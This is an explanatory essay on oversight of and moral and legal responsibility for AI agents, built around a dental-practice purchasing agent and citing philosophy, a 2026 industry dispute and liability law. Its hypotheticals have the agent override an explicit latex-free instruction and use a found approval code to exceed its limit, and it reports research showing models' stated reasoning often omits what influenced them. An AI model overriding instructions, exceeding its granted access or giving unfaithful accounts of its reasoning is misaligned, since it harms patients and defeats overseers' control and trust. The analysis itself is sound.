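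The proposal would require companies to publish their lists and would not dictate what goes on them. A public list would let outsiders notice if a company quietly shortened it. The examples of decisions to reserve for people include shutting down agents or training runs, but waiting for a person could be dangerous when an agent is already misbehaving. An automatic stop might have been safer in the OpenAI incident in which a run continued for two and a half hours after a person began to review it. A company could let software pause a run and require a person to decide whether to restart it. It would need to exempt monitors from automatic pauses, because switching off a monitor weakens oversight.

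A list also can't protect decisions that agents have already shaped by choosing the experiments, running the safety tests and summarising the results. That is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to name the approvers and also test them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly over this question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. As an example, they say people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

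Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep "agency over the future" and, at a conference that month, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Critics told Mills that handing over some decisions would gradually lead people towards giving up their free will.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he mentioned one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that in many cases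 people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepted limits on the second kind too, especially where AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate supervision. He also complained that rivals talked about human control without substantially changing what they built. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)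 that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both oppose government by AI, and both sell agents that do more and more work alone. The self-driving car is a good argument for handing driving over to AI, because nearly everyone agrees on what a crash is, regulators can count crashes, and people can go back to driving. The argument doesn't carry over to distributing a country's resources, because people disagree about what a good result is, and whoever controls the distribution may be able to resist correction.

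Amodei's distinction is useful for those two cases, but many public decisions fall between them. An agent that handles a housing-benefit claim from start to finish completes a task, but if it refuses the claim, it also exercises public power over the applicant. Whether the agent may refuse claims depends on how much discretion the law leaves, whether the applicant can get reasons and a fresh human decision, and whether the authority could still process claims if it switched the agent off.

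## Why handing over the act does not hand over moral responsibility

The owner of the dental practice decides on dismissals herself and lets the agent buy gloves. Suppose the supplier runs out of the usual nitrile gloves, so the agent buys a €60 box of another brand, within all its limits and without asking anyone. The new gloves contain latex. A hygienist, who has only ever seen nitrile gloves in the stockroom, puts on a pair without reading the label, and a patient with a severe latex allergy spends two nights in hospital.

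The owner could truthfully tell the patient that the agent chose the gloves. The patient would still want to know why a dental practice let software choose them, and who will apologise and pay for her lost wages. The word "responsible" covers all of these, which is why arguments about responsibility for AI agents often go wrong.

### What "responsible" can mean

*Causal responsibility* concerns what brought the harm about. The agent's order and the hygienist's use of the gloves both helped cause it. This sense implies no judgement of anyone's conduct, since a storm can be causally responsible for a flood.

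*Role responsibility* means the duties that come with a position. The owner has a duty to keep her patients safe, and the manager to read the week's orders on Friday. People have these duties before anything goes wrong, and can fulfil them even if a patient is hurt.

*Answerability* is the duty to explain. Somebody owes the patient an explanation of why the practice bought gloves this way and what checks it had.

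*Blameworthiness* means having done wrong in a way that makes resentment or guilt fitting. It normally requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen, and that they could have acted differently.

The *duty to repair* covers apologising, paying and preventing a repeat. It can exist without blame. A guest who trips on a rug and breaks a vase will offer to replace it, though nobody thinks she did anything wrong.

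How these apply to the owner depends on what she did beforehand. In one version, she knew that some patients had latex allergies but never told the agent to buy latex-free gloves. In the other, she gave that instruction and tested the agent on 200 old orders, but it ignored the instruction anyway.

| Sense | She forgot to require latex-free gloves | She required them and tested the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
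| Causal | The agent's order, her omission, the hygienist's use | The agent's order, the hygienist's use |
| Role | She failed in her duty | She arguably fulfilled it |
| Answerability | She owes an explanation | She owes an explanation |
| Blame | She deserves some | Perhaps nobody at the practice does |
| Repair | The practice should make amends | The practice should make amends |

Only role duties and blame change much between the columns. Nearly all the philosophical dispute is about blame in the right-hand column.

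### The argument that responsibility stays with people

When an AI agent does harm, responsibility stays with people. The agent acts only on authority that a person gave it, and whoever can grant, limit and withdraw that authority answers for its use. It also makes no sense to blame software, which cannot make amends.

The glove order was within the spending authority the owner had given the agent, but an agent can also exceed its authority. If this one found the manager's approval code in a shared file and used it to place a €900 order, nobody would have authorised the order. The owner would still have given it the card and access to the files, so the claim holds if it is about access rather than authority. In a rare case, someone might put an agent and some money on a rented server, lose the password and die. A person would have given the agent its access, but nobody who could stop it would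 be left to answer for what it did next.

The claim about granting and withdrawing authority is too broad. A licensing office grants, limits and withdraws driving licences, but it doesn't answer for every crash, because drivers can answer for themselves and drive for their own purposes, not the office's. The agent, by contrast, was buying gloves for the practice, and no responsible adult acted between the owner's instruction and the order. So the argument depends heavily on the claim that the software can't itself be responsible.

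Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defends that claim by looking at punishment. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fitting target for blame and punishment. Punishment must make its target suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong one. We could dock a machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow finds it hard to imagine that the machine would suffer. Pope Leo XIV reached a similar view from a different starting point, writing in May 2026 that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences" (TheWrap, 2026).

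Suffering may be the wrong test of whether something can be held responsible, since people blame companies, which don't suffer, and fines change how companies behave. But a company has members who can feel ashamed and decide to do better. The purchasing agent can write the patient a well-worded apology, but the practice would pay the compensation, and somebody else would have to fix the agent.

The agent also cannot reliably explain its own actions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but the owner would be unwise to pass on the agent's explanation without checking it against the log.

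A future system might be able to suffer in the way Sparrow requires. He accepts that people could then hold it responsible, but adds that they would also owe it the concern they owe a human soldier. Even then, the system's responsibility would not release its owner from responsibility, because two parties can deserve blame for the same harm, as when a firm sends out a driver it knows to be untrained and he drives recklessly.

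The argument shows that the owner must answer for the gloves and make amends, because the agent works for her benefit, she chose its limits, and she can switch it off. But none of these facts shows that she did anything wrong, so the argument doesn't settle whether she deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which blame seems fitting but no person meets the usual conditions for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea for machines that learn. Matthias argues that it is unfair to hold people responsible unless they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. People can meet these conditions with an ordinary machine because its operating manual describes what it will do. Someone who runs it as described therefore has control and accepts responsibility. A person who burns the house down while using a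 candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and his missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The operator didn't decide to leave him there. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had altered its own settings since delivery. Better engineering wouldn't have removed the mistake either, since a system that learns by trial and error must make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, and that society can't realistically give the machines up.

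Sparrow applies similar reasoning to a harder case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control a machine that learns from experience any more than parents can control children who have left home. The commanding officer's orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it. People can't punish the machine either. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to such weapons.

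Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear full moral responsibility. An army could still blame the commanding officer, but it would be punishing someone for what they could not control. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

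Both arguments require more foresight than blame usually does, since people often deserve blame for risks without being able to predict the particular accident. Matthias dismisses the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. But if the owner knows that 5% of the agent's orders are wrong and it places ten a week, she can expect a wrong one about every fortnight. She can't tell which it will be, but she can foresee that it might be an order for gloves, and that the wrong gloves could be latex. In the version where she forgot the instruction, that foresight is enough to blame her.

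She also controls whether to use an agent. A dental practice can buy gloves without one, though Matthias may be right that nobody can explore Mars or run a large bank of lifts without learning machines.

Matthias's argument from learning also fits today's language-model agents only in part. The developer usually finishes training the model before release, and the agent often keeps its memory between tasks as text that a person could read. But nobody can read off what a large neural network has learned, as Matthias pointed out about much smaller ones. The agent's surroundings affect its behaviour more than he could have expected, because any web page it reads may change what it does next, and its supplier may replace the underlying model overnight.

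Suppose, then, that she did require latex-free gloves and did test the agent. The log shows that it read "contains latex" on the product page and ordered the box anyway, because every other brand would have arrived late. An employee who did that would clearly deserve blame. If the supplier's page had been wrong, we would call the order an accident, but here it looks like a wrongful choice, and the only candidate for the wrongdoer is software. That is uncomfortable even though the owner used the agent carefully.

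### Closing the gap, denying it or living with it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify the kind of control that would keep people responsible. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds people responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the way a person decides, and set two conditions.

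The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For the purchasing agent, it becomes:

- If the gloves contained latex, the agent would not order them.
- If they did not, and the practice needed them, it would.

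Both statements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. An agent might buy nitrile gloves for two years only because they were the cheapest. It would have a perfect record, but it would not be tracking anybody's concern for allergic patients.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Under this condition, nobody needs to approve each order, as long as such a person understood and accepted the arrangement beforehand.

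The gap can still arise on their account. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the tracing condition, which leaves a gap. The dental practice could have the same problem if the developer knew that the agent sometimes ignored product warnings but the owner didn't know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that better design, training and institutions can prevent such gaps. They also concede that control doesn't ensure good conduct. An owner who knowingly let the agent buy latex to save money would have all the control their account requires.

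The account leaves many practical questions open, including whose reasons the system should track and how reliably. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory one could act on.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated but *supervised* kind of agency. They pursue goals within limited domains and under rules, while some authority can stop them or take over. He infers that the machine acts together with the people who start, supervise and manage it, rather than by itself, so we should look for responsibility in what those people do. He thinks this leaves much less room for gaps in responsibility, though he doesn't say there are none.

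The reply is more convincing about supervision than about collaboration. De Jong (2019) objects in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that several people may be involved without obviously collaborating. The owner, the supplier's web designer and the engineers who trained the model have probably never heard of one another. *Instrumental Robots* accepts that current AI has supervised agency but rejects the step to collaboration, and treats the machine as a special kind of instrument that people use. That seems closer to how the owner regards her agent. Nyholm's account also requires people who can supervise effectively, and the experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that many can.

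Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding people responsible is a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. Even if nobody deserves resentment, the patient can still demand an explanation, and people can still correct the system. This is right about answerability, and it explains why the owner can't just dismiss the matter. But it doesn't identify anyone to blame for the order in the log, so someone worried specifically about blame could object that Tigard answers a different question.

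John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and partly welcomes them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. The doctor who chooses may suffer guilt and blame for years even though no innocent option existed. Letting a machine choose could spare people some of that guilt and blame. Danaher concedes that delegation has drawbacks of its own, and doesn't recommend it for every hard choice. His argument doesn't cover the choice between latex and nitrile gloves, which wasn't tragic in this sense. Even in the ventilator case, the family of the patient who died may want a person to explain the decision, and sparing the doctor means giving them less of that.

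Other philosophers ask whether someone could *take* responsibility without being at fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would try to comfort the driver, but think something was wrong with him if he felt only what a bystander feels. A careful owner whose agent causes harm is in much the same position.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose formalising this arrangement. Someone who accepts a prestigious office would agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, with no other causal link to its actions. They concede that the officer need not have controlled anything. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), rejects agreeing beforehand to bear blame and punishment, and argues that people can instead take on answerability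 after the harm. The owner can volunteer to be the person who explains and apologises, but volunteering can't make her guilty. Kiener's version seems better. It gives the patient most of what she is owed without pretending that a careful person was careless, and it leaves the gap in blame open.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody quite deserves the blame for a failure, people who want somebody to blame may choose whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built it.

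One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

The title "human in command" can easily create such a person. Suppose that after the latex incident the owner puts the manager in command of purchasing. Every Friday the manager gets forty orders to read, after the gloves have arrived. He still can't change the list of approved products or switch the agent off. When the next box of latex arrives, his name will be on the report. The owner has given him duties without the means to fulfil them, and the title makes it look as though he failed.

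The seller of the agent can also shift blame to the owner. If the seller tells customers in its terms to check everything the agent buys, but promises in its advertisements that they won't need to, the terms exist mainly for that purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that assigning legal responsibility to someone who lacked the relevant control may be morally unfair and hard to enforce in court.

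An organisation can check for this problem before anything goes wrong by listing, for each person who would be blamed, what they could find out, change and stop in the time they would have. If the manager would be blamed for latex gloves but could neither see the material nor cancel the order, he is a crumple zone, and the owner should either give him those powers or take the blame off him. The list should include what people could have found out as well as what they did find out, because otherwise an owner who never opened the log could claim that she had no control.

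### What a superior must have known and been able to do

Armies have long had to decide when to blame a superior for acts that someone else chose. Under the usual standard, commanders are to blame for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander can be to blame without having ordered or predicted the particular act.

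Most of this applies to the owner. She has effective control if she can limit the agent's spending and stop it quickly. "Should have known" means she can't escape blame by ignoring returned goods or error reports. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, but she can withdraw its authority, tell the agent's supplier what happened and warn the other people it might affect.

It is less clear how much she must know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war where it will be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Both writers doubt that commanders will manage this in practice just because a procedure requires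 it. The owner's list is more manageable. She needs to know roughly how often the agent buys the wrong thing, whether it respects the latex rule, who can cancel the card while she is treating a patient, and whether a forged email could mislead it. If she can't find these things out, she should give the agent a narrower job, such as reordering exactly the same gloves.

Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by appealing to the chain of command. Military hierarchies already distribute responsibility among people at different levels and limit what each subordinate may decide, so the creators of an autonomous weapon and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. But a commander's responsibility normally adds to the soldier's own. When a machine replaces the soldier, the superiors' shares may not add up to the blame a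 soldier would have deserved.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers fits better here, but it also weakens his argument. People do blame the adults who send children into battle, even for killings those adults didn't order, because it is wrong to hand a rifle to someone who can't be responsible. Sparrow could accept this, since he thinks armies shouldn't deploy the machines either. But it means that a superior can deserve blame for what an uncontrollable subordinate does, provided it was wrong to deploy the subordinate. Letting software buy gloves is not wrong in itself, but it becomes wrong if the owner has no good reason to trust the agent with the job.

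Employers are closer to the owner's everyday position. They answer for their employees' mistakes partly because they profit from the work and choose who does it. An employer who has checked a new buyer's references, explained the job and looked over the first few orders has usually done enough to avoid blame. The owner probably has to do more for an agent. A human buyer who has worked in a dental practice knows why latex matters and would worry about losing the job after such a mistake. Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of managing someone who acts for you, may not work on agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. The owner therefore needs software that restricts the agent to a list of approved products, because the owner can't rely on its good sense as an employer can with an employee.

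### Developer, deployer and user

The owner is only the last of several people who could have prevented the order. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI distinguish the developer of the model, the deployer who builds and runs a service on it, and the user who sets the agent to work. (Under the EU's AI Act, the dental practice itself would be the deployer.) They propose, as a minimum standard, that at least one human party should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

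| Party | What it could know | What it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | How often the model overrides an explicit instruction | Training, testing and what it tells its customers |
| Purchasing service | Which substitute products customers have sent back | The rules for substitutes, the warnings and the logs |
| Dental practice | Which patients have allergies | The list of products, the limits and the check on new brands |

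No party in the table knows everything that mattered. The developer may have seen the model ignore instructions but has never heard of this patient, while the practice knows about the patient but may not know that the model sometimes ignores instructions. A developer that keeps quiet about a known weakness makes an accident more likely and also deprives the owner of the knowledge she needs to be fully responsible, so it deserves more of the blame when the accident happens.

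One party's fault need not reduce another's blame. If the developer hid the failing and the owner also forgot the latex rule, each can deserve as much blame as if the other had behaved well. Compensation, however, has a fixed total. If the patient lost €3,000, she should receive €3,000 in all, and somebody has to decide how much each party pays.

It is also possible that everyone took reasonable care and the patient still ended up in hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. The patient shouldn't have to work out who was responsible. The practice chose to treat her with gloves that an agent had bought, so it should answer to her first and make amends, then pursue the service and the developer for their shares. It can pursue them only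 if the service kept a log and the contract entitles the practice to see it.

### A faceless entity

Some people would go further and make AI systems legal persons, able to own money and be party to a court case. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October, warned that giving these systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. People who suffer harm would have to confront "a faceless entity", in the English wording published in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* (Christian, 2026) reports that several Catholic bishops have since endorsed an open letter protesting efforts in Delaware and Argentina to recognise companies that AI agents operate.

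The Pope warns of a risk, but legal personhood need not remove anyone's moral responsibility. Companies are already legal persons, and people still blame directors for what they do through their companies. A well-insured company run by an agent might pay the patient sooner than three firms blaming one another. But she is owed more than money, and such a company may have no director who can explain what happened or feel ashamed of it.

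A company run by an agent may also be unable to pay damages. Suppose such a company sold the practice the gloves and has €100 in the bank. The patient could win €3,000 in court but collect only €100. Whoever set the company up, gave it so little money and took the profits would still owe her an explanation and the other €2,900, even if the law let them keep the money.

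## Who is legally liable for what an agent does

The patient who reacted to the latex gloves can't recover her €3,000 from the purchasing agent, because it isn't a legal person and has no money. Her lawyer has to find a human or an organisation to sue. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, treats AI systems as tools, so a court only has to decide which people or companies should answer for the harm.

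Legal liability is different from blame. An owner may have to pay for a loss despite having been careful, or may owe nothing for a loss they carelessly caused if no legal rule covers it. How much the manager's approval matters depends on the kind of claim.

| Route | What someone must prove | What a human approval changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | That the practice made the agreement and didn't keep it | Little, except as proof that somebody authorised the order |
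| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and foreseeable harm that the breach caused | It may show that the practice took care, or that it didn't |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong that an employee committed in the course of the job | It adds an employee who may have committed one |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused a kind of damage the law covers | It is a weak defence for the maker |
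| Criminal law | A prohibited act and, usually, a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | It gives prosecutors a person to charge |

### Contracts that nobody has read

American states allowed programs to form contracts long before today's AI agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 of the act covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person's review. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version of the section, *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and so can a program and a person.

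Suppose an AI agent at a dental practice in West Virginia orders forty boxes of small gloves when the staff need medium, and the supplier's website accepts the order automatically. The practice now has a contract for small gloves, even though nobody at either firm has read it.

Section 14 leaves the effect of the mistake to ordinary contract law. When only one side made a mistake, that side can usually escape the contract only if the other knew or should have known about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier has no reason to suspect an order for forty small boxes, but it might well suspect an order for 4,000 from a practice that has always bought forty.

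When software accepts an order, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a currency exchange led one firm's trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program, found no plan to exploit such a mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. The one dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test suits AI agents better, because the people who build an agent can't know which orders it will place or accept.

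The manager's approval therefore changes little between the practice and the supplier, because the order would probably bind the practice without it. The approval matters more between the practice and the company that sold it the agent. If that company's terms make customers responsible for every order they approve, the manager's approval can move the cost of the agent's mistake to the practice.

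The Act has a separate rule for people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A person who types 400 instead of 40 may cancel the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person promptly reports it and returns the goods unused. The rule doesn't protect owners from their own software.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, under that person's control, and who owes them duties such as loyalty. Software can't agree to anything or owe anyone a duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

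Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argued that courts should apply agency law anyway, because its rules on authority give sensible results. The choice matters most when an agent exceeds its limits, as when the purchasing agent uses the manager's approval code to place a €900 order. If the agent is only an instrument, the order looks like the owner's own act, even if she didn't want it. Under agency law, the order binds her if she gave the supplier reason to believe that the agent had authority. A supplier who saw a valid account and code would probably win if it had never heard of the €500 limit, but would have a much weaker case if she had told it about the limit.

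The objection to applying agency law to software is that this law also protects the people on either side of an agent. A human buyer who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the employer or the supplier, but software has no money to pay them. Courts could still borrow the rules on authority without the rules on an agent's duties, which seems the best course. The owner could then take the simple precaution of telling her three suppliers what the agent may spend.

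Courts can also apply agency law to the company that makes the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a firm whose software screened job applicants could count as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because the employers had allegedly delegated the screening to it.

Air Canada tried to escape liability by treating its chatbot as a separate agent. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on the airline's website. According to its answer, passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents,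 servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The argument would probably have failed for a human employee too, since companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers.

Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, not as a breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

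Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that it is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms the airline relied on, so a company that supplied this evidence might do better.

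### Negligence and the AB 316 rule

If the patient sues the practice for negligence, the main dispute will be over whether it took reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the chance of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < PL

The test resembles the calculation for when an agent should ask. Suppose an order has a 5% chance of doing €1,000 of harm to patients. Even a manager who stops only 13.6% of wrong orders prevents €6.80 of expected harm for €2 of his time, so leaving him out would be careless. But the patient's lawyer can point to any precaution the practice didn't take. If a program that rejects latex products would have cost €1 an order and prevented nearly all the harm, the manager's approval doesn't make the practice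 careful.

Courts rarely have such figures, and they also require the harm to be foreseeable. The California committee's analysis acknowledges that this requirement may be hard to meet with autonomous AI, because an agent may do something that its owner didn't want and that no human design choice explains. A defendant could then argue that the agent alone caused the harm.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to Public.Law's copy of *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* records that the governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

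TechNet, a trade group, complained that an earlier version of the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error and so risk imposing *strict liability* (liability without fault). The committee replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability and removed only a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The final text should reassure TechNet, but a company barred from arguing that "the agent did it by itself" can get around the ban by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition narrow, and the patient would still have to prove that somebody was careless.

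In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have given claimants more help. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs a patient's claim that a dental practice used an agent carelessly.

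### When the reviewer is an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong. If the manager carelessly approves the latex gloves, the patient can claim compensation from the practice without proving that the owner made a mistake.

An AI agent is not an employee and has no duty of care to breach, so the doctrine doesn't apply when the agent orders the gloves on its own. The patient would have to show that the owner was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising the agent. A practice that replaces a human buyer with software may therefore reduce its liability, even if the software makes the same mistakes, though adding a reviewer brings some of that liability back.

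*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using AI in place of a person. That is fair to anyone the software harms, but courts would need a standard for judging the software's conduct. Finding one is easy when a self-driving car runs a stop sign, and harder when a program ranks 500 loan applications in a way no person would.

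The California committee also asks whether owners will claim that a rogue agent acted outside the scope of its duties, as an employer can when a driver takes the company van on a private trip. The comparison is weak for purchasing, because an agent that breaks a rule while ordering gloves is still buying supplies for the practice.

### The EU's new product rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving it was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) extends this to software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the provider's. Companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers. A practice that builds its own agent may also count as one, because the definition includes making a product for one's own use. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside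 commercial activity.

The directive covers only some of the ways in which the dental practice's agent could do harm.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A patient spends two nights in hospital | Yes, including lost income, if a defect in the agent caused it |
| The practice loses €900 on the wrong gloves | No, because only people can claim, and not for purely financial loss |
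| The agent deletes the appointment book | No, because the practice uses the data professionally |
| The agent emails a patient's history to a stranger | No, although the patient may have a claim under data-protection law |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A purchasing agent that overrides an instruction to avoid latex might well fail that test. Its maker can't excuse it just by calling the behaviour unexpected, because under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

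The maker also gets little protection from the manager's approval. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A third party's act or omission doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. If the agent was defective and the manager approved the gloves without reading the request, the patient can still recover full compensation from the maker, which may then seek a contribution from the practice under national law.

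She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive doesn't require her to explain how the AI works. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The maker still escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers may argue that it covers many failures of large neural networks. It is harder to use if that kind of failure was already known, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, and member states may remove it for particular kinds of product.

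The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the rules into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. This deadline matters to the patient because people generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. However, a substantial modification makes an existing product count as new, even if it comes from an update or an AI system's continued learning. A company that replaces the model behind an old agent may therefore bring the agent under the new directive.

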